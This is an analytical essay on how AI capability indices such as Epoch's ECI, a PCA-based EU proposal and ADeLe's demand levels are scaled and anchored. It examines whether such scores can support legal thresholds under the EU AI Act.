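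A second scale could match the ECI up to 150 and double every distance above that. A model at 155 would move to 160, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would keep their scores. To predict a benchmark result from the new scores, an evaluator would halve the part of each score above 150, for both the model and the benchmark, and then use Epoch's formula. A model with an ECI of 155 has a predicted score of 68% on WeirdML with either scale, and the two scales fit all past and future results equally well. But the ten points from 150 to 160 on the ECI become twenty on the second scale, while the distance from 140 to 150 is unchanged. Steady progress of ten points a year on the ECI would therefore appear to double in speed once models passed 150. Epoch AI treats a change in the slope of its trend as a sign of faster or slower progress, and that conclusion also depends on the spacing of the scale.

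Psychometricians have known about this for decades. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found in six sets of test data that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes, and showed that a different ability scale could remove this pattern. Ballou reproduces one of Lord's conversions, in which θ is ability on the usual scale and the new value is proportional to

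−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

On the new scale, the step from θ = 1 to θ = 2 is about three times as long as the step from −2 to −1. Lord saw no firm reason to prefer either scale.

It is tempting to reply that Epoch's formula is simpler than one with a halving rule. But other formulas are just as simple. If C* = exp(C) and D* = exp(D), the ECI formula becomes

expected score = 1 / (1 + (D*/C*)^a)

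On this scale, equal gaps in ECI become equal ratios, so each ten-point step is longer than the one before.

The data also don't clearly favour the S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. When predicting results held back from the fit, the straight line explained 86.8% of the variation and the S-shaped curve 86.4%. The choice matters most near saturation. Going from 80% to 95% on a benchmark takes a slightly larger gain in capability than going from 50% to 80% if the curve is S-shaped, but only half as large a gain if it is a straight line.

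Ballou sets out a serious argument that IRT can produce interval scales. If a question that is harder for one person is harder for everybody, and the chances of success also follow certain rules about spacing, then people and questions can be placed on a scale where the chance of success depends only on the sum or difference of their values. The only changes that preserve this are a new zero and a new unit. Ballou accepts the mathematics but finds the conditions hard to verify. AI benchmarks probably violate even the first condition, because some Claude and Gemini models have opposite strengths in coding and images. The argument also singles out one spacing only if capability and difficulty have to combine by addition or subtraction, and the version with D*/C* does not combine them that way.

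Epoch's claim holds only for odds. According to its formula, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, wherever on the scale the gain occurs. Two ten-point gains need not be equally useful or equally dangerous. Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not be linear in the ECI, and says that when the index was launched, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, ten points would take a model from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks, and the next ten to sixteen-hour tasks. The second gain is larger in hours, but the two are equal in doublings.

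Schools have already faced this problem in practice. Methods that judge teachers by their students' progress assume that a five-point gain means the same for weak and strong students. Ballou found that estimates of schools' and teachers' effects changed when he used only the order of the scores.

### What this means for legal wording

The next table puts five invented models on the ECI and on the stretched scale from the example above.

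| Model | ECI | Stretched scale |
|---|---|---|
| Elm | 165 | 180 |
| Fir | 158 | 166 |
| Hazel | 153 | 156 |
| Larch | 150 | 150 |
| Maple | 140 | 140 |

A law that covers every model "at or above Hazel" covers Elm, Fir and Hazel on both scales. A law that covers every model "within ten points of the best" covers Elm and Fir on the ECI but only Elm on the stretched scale. Under the second law, Fir's developer would have legal duties on the ECI but not on the stretched scale, although the test results are the same.

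"Twice as capable as Maple" has no meaning on either scale. Elm's score is 1.18 times Maple's on the ECI and 1.29 times Maple's on the stretched scale. Subtracting 115 from every ECI score changes no prediction, but it reduces Elm's score from 165 to 50 and Maple's from 140 to 25, making Elm's score exactly twice Maple's.

| Legal wording | Scale needed |
|---|---|
| "at or above model X" | Ordinal |
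| "among the ten highest-scoring models" | Ordinal |
| "at least 160 on a named version of the index" | Ordinal |
| "within ten points of the best model" | Interval |
| "ten points above the developer's previous model" | Interval |
| "at least 90% of the best score" | Ratio |
| "twice as capable as model X" | Ratio |

A fixed threshold such as 160 only requires the scale to rank models in order, because it has an exact equivalent on the other scale, in this case 170. The law must still name the scale and its version. The 90% rule also depends on where the scale's zero is. On the ECI scores above, it sets the threshold at 148.5 and covers every model except Maple. If Epoch had set all its scores 100 points lower, the same rule would cover only Elm.

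The EU AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models requires only that models be ranked. But a rule that covered only models equal to the best would miss close competitors, so drafters may want to add a margin. They could do this without an interval scale by choosing a somewhat weaker reference model. They could also state the margin in odds, such as by covering any model whose odds of solving a named set of tasks are at least half the best model's. Or they could write the spacing of Epoch's scores into law. That rule would be clear, but the legislature would have to justify a ten-point margin whose size depends on Epoch's choice of curve.

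Some researchers, including the developers of ADeLe, which rates tasks by the abilities they demand, are trying to build capability scales with a true zero. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes a test in which models continue sequences, with difficulty measured in bits, the unit of information. A small "reference" language model determines how many bits it takes to describe the pattern behind a sequence, and the time needed to work out the pattern adds more. In a trial with twelve models, difficulty had a correlation of −0.79 with success, and the models' ability scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the ECI. Zero has a natural meaning on this scale, but the number of bits still depends on the reference model. For one sequence, the lowest total found was 272 bits with one reference model and 234 with another. Also, a score of twice as many bits means a model is twice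 as capable only if one accepts this definition of capability.

### Averages and IRT rest on different theories of capability

Even the ranking of the models can depend on the scoring method. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every way of scoring a benchmark contains a theory of what capability is, though the theory is usually unstated. An average treats all questions as equally informative and defines capability as the expected share of correct answers. IRT treats capability as a hidden quantity that produces the answers, and it treats some questions as more informative about that quantity than others.

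As an example, take four equally difficult questions, two with a slope of 2 and two with a slope of 0.5. A model called Oak solves only the two steep ones, and a model called Pine solves only the other two. Both have an accuracy of 50%. The best-fitting capability in IRT is the one at which

sum of a × (expected score) = sum of a over the questions solved

The right-hand side is 4 for Oak and 1 for Pine. If the questions have difficulty 0, Oak's capability is 0.86 and Pine's is −0.86. Oak scores higher because success on a steep question is stronger evidence that a model's capability exceeds the question's difficulty. If a law covered every model "at or above Oak", Pine would be covered under averaging and exempt under IRT. CAISI's version of IRT, which has no slopes, would give both models the same score.

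Jo and Wilson tested seven open-source models on eight tasks, using several wordings of each question. Averaging and IRT mostly ranked the models in the same order, so the choice between them may often make little difference to a rule based on rank. The scores were less consistent. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower IRT ability on the task with easier questions. Jo and Wilson also point out that both approaches treat errors as random, whereas AI models often make systematic errors when wording changes slightly.

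They do not think any one theory is always best. They ask evaluators to state what a higher score means, which sources of variation they have accounted for, and whether another theory would give the same result. They also consider the objection that benchmarks are practical tools for developers and need no theory. They accept that such tools are legitimate, but reply that unstated assumptions cause trouble when people use the scores for other purposes. Setting a legal threshold would clearly be one such purpose.

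Perrier wants to go further and create a formal measurement theory for AI, partly so that regulators could base licensing thresholds on validated measures. Anyone reporting a measurement would have to specify what they measured, which numbers they used and how the two correspond. He acknowledges that a single scale of capability might not exist, because one model can beat another on some tasks and lose on others. His paper outlines a research programme and does not yet give regulators a way to check whether a particular index is an interval scale.

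## Scores measured against other AI models

Benchmark results don't determine the zero or the unit of a capability scale, so the people who build the scale have to set them, usually by comparing each model with other AI models. The reference can be frozen, which means it consists of particular models, such as GPT-5, and stays the same however far other models advance. A moving reference, such as "the most advanced models", changes as developers release better ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a frozen reference, and the EU AI Act has a moving one.

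### The two models behind the ECI

Epoch first estimates every model's capability on a raw scale and then converts it with the formula

score = 130 + 20 × (C − A) / (B − A)

where C is the model's raw capability, A is that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and B is that of GPT-5. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between these two models. The Celsius scale once worked in a similar way, with 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point. But water behaves the same every year, whereas A and B are estimates that change when Epoch adds data.

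Suppose A is 0 and B is 2. A model with a raw capability of 4 scores 170, and one with a raw capability of 1 scores 140. Neither model is changed or retested, but new test results move B to 2.1 and leave everything else the same. The stronger model's score drops to 168.1 and the weaker one's to 139.5. If the new results had moved A to 0.1 instead, the stronger model's score would have risen to 171.1, and the weaker one's would again have dropped to 139.5.

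A change in B shifts each score in proportion to its distance from 130. That distance is at most 20 points for models between the two anchors, but today's frontier models score well above both. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, a score of 162.5. If the gap between the anchors turned out to be 5% wider, with A and Fable 5's raw capability unchanged, its score would fall to 160.9, and a law with a threshold of 162 would no longer cover it.

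The conversion also explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no error bars. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch separately converts each draw it uses to estimate uncertainty. The anchors are set to exactly 130 and 150 in every draw, so any uncertainty about their capability is included in the other models' intervals. If one draw has B at 2 and the next has it at 2.1, a model at raw 4 in both gets 170 and then 168.1. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o1, which lies between the anchors, is 2.8 points wide. Fable 5's interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, more than twice as wide. Its distance from the anchors and a shortage of tests hard enough for it are probably both reasons. These are the right intervals for a law that uses GPT-5 as its reference model, because they show how certain it is that a model is ahead of GPT-5.

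Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* notes that the method measures models relative to other large language models. A task that all models do poorly on therefore counts as difficult, even if most people could do it easily.

Epoch AI warns that it may also revisit the anchors as it adds models and benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) already re-anchored the Elo scale of two of its tests in September 2026, to make the ratings more stable as new models join. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are based on head-to-head comparisons, so a model's rating also depends on the models it is compared with.

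### Which model does the name refer to?

When Epoch launched the index, it gave 150 to GPT-5 at the "medium" reasoning setting, which limits how long the model works on an answer. A later table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 150 to "GPT-5 (high)". If GPT-5 does better at the higher setting, B goes up and the scores of later models go down, although the anchor is still called GPT-5 and still scores 150.

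Under the current rule in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Epoch takes a model's best result on each benchmark across all settings, but only combines results for models that share a name and a release date. It treats the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on different days as separate models, so a law that named only "GPT-4o" would not make clear which version it covered. "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is ambiguous too, because Anthropic released one model under that name in June 2024 and another in October.

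### When a reference model disappears

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as retired on 28 October 2025, eleven weeks after the company announced the date. Requests to a retired model fail on Anthropic's platforms, but some partners, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own retirement dates.

The ECI can still be calculated after an anchor model is withdrawn, because the model's old test results still exist. But once a model is gone from every platform, outsiders cannot run it on new benchmarks. As newer models saturate the benchmarks Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested on, the estimate of its distance from the frontier depends more and more on intermediate models that were tested on both old and new benchmarks.

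Losing access to a reference model would be more of a problem for a legal threshold. If a law covers every model "at or above model X" and the regulator replaces one of the benchmarks, someone has to run X on the replacement. A developer that disputes X's original result would also want to repeat the test. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to make past models available again someday. This gives a regulator little assurance of access. The regulator could require guaranteed access to the reference model, or choose an open-weight model and keep its own copy.

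### Anthropic's own version of the index

Scores from two indices can be incomparable even when the indices use the same method. In April 2026, Anthropic published results from its internal version of the ECI in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. A day later, Anthropic (2026) reworded that section to distinguish its "internal fork" from Epoch's public leaderboard.

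A third-party summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, says that the internal version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Anthropic combined these results with Epoch's public data, but few results connect the two sets, so the summary warns that the scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic's extra tests produce different estimates of A, B and C in the formula. Even if Anthropic gives 130 and 150 to the same two models, other models can get different scores, as they did when new data moved B from 2 to 2.1.

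This matters little for Anthropic, which uses the scores to see whether progress is speeding up. It fits two straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes. If a different choice of anchors stretched every score by 5%, both slopes would become 5% steeper and their ratio would stay the same.

If a company used its internal score to show that it was below a public threshold, outsiders could not recalculate the score, because the tests are private. Anthropic published its internal scores only as a plot, so outsiders cannot even read them precisely. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values extracted from the image.

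### "The most advanced models" as a moving reference

Under Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced. If only one does, then only that model and its equals qualify, but if ten do, matching the weakest of them may be enough. The definition also gives no date for the comparison, so it is unclear whether a model that once matched the most advanced models still qualifies after newer ones surpass it.

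It can also be unclear which model is ahead, because different models lead on different tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 61.2%. But Gemini 4 Carbon led on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, with 53.9% against 51.4% for Fable 5.2. Anyone who wants to name the most advanced model has to decide how much each test counts, and a capability score is one way to do that.

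The lead also changes quickly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, but o1's lead, the second longest, lasted a little over three months.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says that the compute threshold should change over time and be supplemented with benchmarks. These benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, but the recital doesn't specify which ones to use or how to combine them.

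### A worked-out proposal for the EU

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested a method intended only to identify models whose capabilities match the most advanced ones. They left open whether it is suitable for classifying models as posing systemic risk. They wrote as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and their report does not state the Commission's position.

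They propose that regulators choose benchmarks that are widely accepted, general, public and affordable. As a rough guide to cost, they suggest at most $1,000 and three days' work for one skilled person. A benchmark should also not be saturated, which they define as the three best models all being within one percentage point of the maximum. Their suggested set has six benchmarks, including two that test whether a model can carry out longer programming and machine-learning tasks. Their worked example uses the other four:

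- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers per question
- GPQA Diamond, a set of questions that can take an expert more than half an hour each
- MATH level 5, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark
- HumanEval, a set of programming exercises

They collected results for 33 models as of February 2025 and filled a few gaps with estimates. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the weights:

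score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The analysis takes each result as a fraction, so 73.5% becomes 0.735. Because PCA standardizes the results, a score of 0 means the average of the 33 models, and the size of one unit also depends on those models. The score is therefore relative to other models even before a regulator picks a reference model, and rerunning the analysis on a different group would change every score.

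Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model. They round its score of 0.993 to a threshold of 0.99. They call the choice arbitrary and say that the enforcement authority should make it on legal, policy and risk grounds. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, counting GPT-4o itself. Their table gives version dates for many of the other models but not for GPT-4o.

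A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score

2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90

so no model can ever score higher. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model in the table, already scored 3.11. Once several models get 99% on everything, they all score about 4.80 and the formula can no longer separate them. The ECI has no such maximum. A regulator using the PCA formula would have to replace the benchmarks well before models reached the ceiling, and each replacement means new weights, a new threshold and a new test of the reference model.

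The proposal would use two screening steps to limit how many models take every test. The first step excludes models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second sets minimums of 40% on GPQA and 45% on MATH. Only models that pass both steps take the remaining tests and receive an overall score. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the percentages as illustrative. In their table, the first step alone would exclude 19 of the 33 models. The wording of the second step leaves unclear whether a model is excluded for missing either minimum or only for missing both. Claude 3 Opus missed only the MATH minimum and Llama 3.1 405B only the GPQA minimum, but both were below the overall threshold anyway.

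Besides saving money, these steps can change the result. A hypothetical model that scored 64% on MMLU-Pro, 55% on GPQA, 85% on MATH and 90% on HumanEval would have an overall score of 1.95, well above GPT-4o's, but it would be ruled out after the first test. The 65% minimum is therefore a threshold in its own right, and it favours specialized models that are weak in general knowledge.

### Why a stable ranking can give an unstable classification

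Mistral Large, a French model from November 2024, came tenth with 0.942. It missed GPT-4o's score by 0.051.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Effect on Mistral Large's score relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 69.7% | −0.099 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.9% | 41.9% | −0.065 |
| MATH level 5 | 47.6% | 55.6% | +0.184 |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 86.6% | −0.071 |
| Total | | | −0.051 |

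Dividing the gap of 0.051 by the GPQA weight of 3.27 gives 0.016, so Mistral Large would have closed the gap by scoring 1.6 percentage points higher on GPQA. That is about three more correct answers on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. Exactly three more would have raised its score to 0.9915, enough for a threshold rounded to 0.99 but not for GPT-4o's unrounded 0.993.

Mistral Large also scored eight points higher than GPT-4o in mathematics. If a regulator dropped any one of the other three benchmarks and kept the remaining weights, Mistral Large would overtake GPT-4o. This could easily happen, because Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected that HumanEval was saturated and that MMLU-Pro nearly was.

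Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how robust their ranking is with Kendall's tau. This measure compares two rankings of the same models, pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 if they are identical. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the benchmark results gave a tau of 0.966, which means that nine of the 528 pairs formed by the 33 models changed order. Removing one benchmark at a time gave values from 0.913 to 0.932, or between 18 and 23 reversed pairs. Removing two at a time gave values of at least 0.80. Removing 30 of the 33 models at random gave an average of 0.81. The paper calls these tests preliminary but considers the method robust enough for all practical purposes.

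They are probably right if the aim is a general picture of which models are stronger. But a legal threshold divides the ranking at one point, and tau gives that point no special weight. If only Mistral Large and GPT-4o swapped places, tau would be 0.996, but the law would now cover Mistral Large.

The effect of noise on the score is easy to work out. If each of the four results has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the standard deviation of the score is

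0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) = 0.13

The standard deviation of the noise is two and a half times Mistral Large's distance from the threshold. If the noise is normally distributed and the threshold is fixed at 0.993, Mistral Large would score above it about 35% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model that scored 1.108, would fall below it about 19% of the time. GPT-4o would fall below its own recorded score in half of all repeat tests.

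Hobbhahn and colleagues consider this a lot of noise, and a careful procedure should do better. They specify the form of the prompts and average three runs on three of the four benchmarks. But even with noise of one percentage point, Mistral Large has about a 16% chance of ending up above the threshold. The problem gets worse when many models score near the threshold, which is likely if the regulator keeps moving it to follow the leading group. The table also contains errors, including a badly wrong score for DeepSeek-R1.

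### What happens when the reference moves

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. At each update, the regulator would place the threshold between the weakest model it counts as "most advanced" and the strongest model it does not. The regulator would still have to decide how many models to count as most advanced.

The reference model can change quickly. By July 2025, five months after collecting their data, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Their table includes neither model, but it does include o1-preview, an early version of o1. Using o1-preview as the reference would raise the threshold from 0.99 to 2.79.

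| Model | Score | Covered with GPT-4o as reference | Covered with o1-preview as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.11 | yes | yes |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | yes | yes |
| o1-mini | 2.53 | yes | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.10 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | yes | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.78 | yes | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.34 | yes | no |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | yes | no |
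| GPT-4o | 0.99 | yes | no |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | no | no |

Seven of the nine covered models would drop out. Developers also retire reference models quickly. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026, less than a year after Hobbhahn and colleagues named it as a candidate reference model, and has retired all five of its models in their table.

### Fixed or moving?

With a moving reference, legal duties can stop applying to a model that hasn't changed. DeepSeek-V3 would have the same capabilities after the update as before it, so if it could help somebody carry out a cyberattack in February, it could still do so in July. As an open-weight model, it would also remain on thousands of computers. Its release from the rules would depend entirely on what other companies had built in the meantime. A developer whose model was just above the threshold could put off an expensive evaluation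 in the hope that a competitor's next model would make it unnecessary.

There is a reasonable case for no longer regulating such models. People understand the newest models' abilities least, and a regulator with a small staff may do more good by concentrating on those. An older model also adds less risk once stronger ones are widely available. Dropping older models fits the EU AI Act's definition, which refers to the most advanced models and not to a fixed level of ability. But the argument is weaker if the stronger models have better safeguards or are only open to approved customers, because the older model may then be the best one a criminal can get.

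A fixed reference avoids these odd releases but covers more and more models. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 128.8. In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16 points higher, and Fable 5 scores 34 points higher. Since the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, smaller and cheaper models will also pass any fixed level. In time, a threshold set at GPT-4o would cover nearly every new general-purpose model, including many from small companies. The 10^25 FLOP threshold has the same problem.

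Whether that is a fault depends on the aim of the law, as it does with compute thresholds. Dangerous hacking skill is still dangerous when a hundred models have it, but a law meant for a few leading developers fails its purpose if it covers a hundred models.

As a compromise, a regulator could compare each model with the frontier on its release date and permanently cover those that meet the threshold. A competitor's later release would then not end a model's coverage. But a model released in 2024 could remain under the strict rules while one released two years later with the same score was exempt.

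## Scores measured against people and fixed tasks

An evaluator can tie the scale to what a task requires, how many people can do it or how long they take, instead of comparing AI models with each other as the ECI and the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues do. New models then cannot change the scale. But somebody still has to show that each level corresponds to what it is supposed to measure, which is very hard at the highest levels.

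### How ADeLe turns tasks into levels

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) ties its scale to the tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried it on 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) and published a later version in *Nature* (2026).

The first step is to rate the tasks on ADeLe's 18 rubrics, one for each kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and gives three example tasks per level. A logic puzzle might get 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds. Applying every rubric to 16,108 tasks from 20 benchmarks takes nearly 290,000 ratings, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce them. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 tasks by hand. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86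 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

Next, a model attempts the tasks, and the evaluator calculates its success rate at each level of one demand. A task can be hard for several reasons, so at each level the evaluator leaves out tasks that have a higher level on any other demand. For natural-science knowledge, this left 3,785 tasks.

The last step is to fit the S-shaped curve that the ECI also uses, here with success falling as demand rises:

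success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(a(L − θ)))

L is the demand level, a is the steepness of the curve and θ is the model's ability, the level at which it solves half the tasks. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. If a were 1.2, for example, the model would solve 83% of the tasks at level 3, 59% at level 4 and 30% at level 5.

This score is less sensitive to the choice of tasks than an average. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62% of the natural-science tasks. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 tasks 500 times would lower that figure to below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the model's ability score of 4.3, would stay the same. The score also doesn't depend on other models' results. However, GPT-4o rated the tasks, so a regulator that added new ones would have to keep using the same version of GPT-4o or show that its replacement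 gives the same ratings.

There is good evidence that the ratings are informative. Zhou and colleagues used them to predict which tasks a model would solve. Given one task that the model solved and one that it failed, their predictor gave the solved task the higher chance of success about 84% of the time. The figure was 81% for kinds of task that the predictor had not seen before, and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) later used the demand ratings to predict risk before a model answers. But these predictions use the whole profile of demands, so they don't show that a single average of the abilities would work as well.

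The scale has no upper limit in theory, but the rubrics stop at 5+, which covers every task at or above that level. Scores above 5 therefore come from extending the curve beyond the rated levels. To make the curve fall, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with 0% success at level 20 and give it half the total weight in the fit. Very hard tasks are also scarce. A 2026 post by the ADeLe Team shows that the curves for attention are based on only 19 top-level tasks, and those for verbal expression on one. As on the ECI, the strongest models have the least certain scores, and today's models are far stronger than those in the study.

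### What a level would mean in terms of people

A level of 4 is still hard to interpret without reading the rubric. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose tying the levels to human performance. A task would be at level n if one person in 10^n solves it, which means

n = −log₁₀(share of people who succeed)

A task that one person in 1,000 can solve would be at level 3. OpenAI's o1 has an average ability of 5.33 in the study. If the levels followed this norm, o1 would solve half of the tasks that only one person in about 210,000 (10^5.33) can solve.

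The calibration this assumes is only a proposal. The 5.33 comes from GPT-4o's ratings, which nobody had adjusted to match human success rates. Zhou and colleagues also describe the norm differently. As a rule of thumb, they assume that one person in 10^(n−1) solves a task at level n. They based this on education statistics, with levels 1 to 5 of the knowledge rubrics running roughly from elementary school to graduate study. Their more formal definition requires at least one correct answer in 95% of groups of 10^n people, which implies about three successes per 10^n people.

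| Version of the norm | GPT-4o (3.90) | o1 (5.33) |
|---|---|---|
| One person in 10^n | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 210,000 |
| One person in 10^(n−1) | 1 in 790 | 1 in 21,000 |
| A success in 95% of groups of 10^n | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 71,000 |

The same score can therefore differ tenfold in meaning, and a law that used the norm would have to say which version it meant.

Nobody can check the highest levels directly. If an evaluator gave a task at level 5.33 to 210,000 people, there would be a 37% chance that none of them solved it. Even a rough estimate of the success rate needs about 25 successes, which would take more than five million people. To get around this, Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on tasks of medium difficulty and using a statistical curve to estimate success on harder ones.

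The result then depends heavily on which curve the evaluator fits. Suppose half of people solve tasks of a certain difficulty and 10% solve tasks one step harder. A logistic curve could fit these results, and so could one based on the normal distribution. Halfway between the two points, the curves predict almost the same success rate, 25% and 26%. Two steps beyond the harder tasks, the logistic curve predicts that one person in 730 succeeds, and the other curve predicts one in 16,600. The same task is therefore at level 2.9 or 4.2, depending on the curve, and test results from the middle of the range would hardly help the evaluator choose between the two curves.

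Burden and colleagues also suggest recruiting people who are likely to succeed on the hardest tasks. Their results can show that a task is solvable, but not how rare the ability is in the population. Guessing on multiple-choice tests causes another problem. MMLU-Pro, one of ADeLe's sources, has ten options per question, so about one person in ten can guess the right answer. Unless the wrong options are especially tempting, no question like this could rank above level 1 on the proposed norm, however advanced its subject. An evaluator would have to correct for guessing or remove the options.

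### Whose performance counts as human

A task's level also depends on who takes the test. Suppose one adult in 10,000 works in a field, and half of those specialists can solve a task that nobody else can. One adult in 20,000 can then solve it, which puts it at level 4.3. If only the specialists take the test, the same task is at level 0.3.

Burden and colleagues think that the reference group should suit the ability being tested, perhaps the general population for language comprehension and people with technical training for scientific reasoning. This makes each comparison more sensible, but a 4 in one domain would no longer mean the same as a 4 in another, so averaging scores across domains would make little sense. For a legal threshold, a single, precisely defined population is probably better, even if it suits some domains badly. The definition would need to cover age, country and education,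 as well as how much time people had and which tools they could use.

Comparing a model with the human average would still require these choices, and it would lose information. Suppose everyone scores 50% on one benchmark, while people's scores on another are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The human average is 50% on both, but a model that scores 40% on both does worse than everyone on the first and better than 40% of people on the second.

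### Is it a ratio scale?

Zhou and colleagues designed ADeLe as a ratio scale, so a level of 6 should mean twice the demand of a level of 3. Level 0 has a natural meaning because a task may make no demand at all of a given kind. For the other levels, Burden and colleagues give the convention that doubling the demand halves the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the log odds).

The fitted curve doesn't follow this convention, which halves the log odds when the level doubles. The curve's log odds are a(θ − L), where a is steepness, θ is ability and L is level. With an ability of 4.3 and a steepness of 1.2, they are 2.76 at level 2 and 0.36 at level 4, while the convention gives 1.38 at level 4. The predicted success rate at level 4 is therefore 59% under the curve and 80% under the convention. A different steepness would not help, because half of a positive number is still positive.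 Under the convention, a model that solved more than half the tasks at level 1 would also solve more than half at levels 2, 4, 8 and so on, so it would never reach the 50% point that defines its ability.

Ratios between levels are easier to justify when the scale is based on how many people succeed. If one person in 10^n succeeds at level n, everybody succeeds at level 0, and using powers of 2 instead of 10 would change only the size of the unit. But the ratios depend on getting the exponent right. If the exponent is n−1 instead of n, everybody succeeds at level 1, and measured from there, level 6 is two and a half times level 3 instead of twice. The ratios also describe how rare success is among people. Going from one person in 1,000 to one in a million doubles the level, but it's not obvious that the task is twice as demanding.

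Without calibration against people, the ratings are best treated as ordered categories. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics only show examples in order, although they interpret the numbers as more than ranks. As an ordinal scale, ADeLe would support a rule such as "level 4 or above" but not one such as "twice the level of an earlier model".

### Applying the levels to the EU's definition

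Burden and colleagues wrote their framework as an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. All four had also worked on ADeLe, so their recommendation of it is not independent. They address whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, which comes before the question of whether it poses systemic risk. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

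They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and select four domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- forming concepts, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

An evaluator would measure a model's level in each domain and combine the results. They consider three kinds of mean:

arithmetic = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k) / k
geometric = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_k)^(1/k)
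harmonic = k / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x_k)

A hypothetical model with levels of 5, 5, 5 and 2 has an arithmetic mean of 4.25, a geometric mean of 3.98 and a harmonic mean of 3.64. With a threshold of 4.0, it would qualify only on the arithmetic mean, which lets strong domains make up for a weak one.

In practice the choice made little difference, because most of the 15 models had fairly even abilities. The table shows some of their results.

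| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

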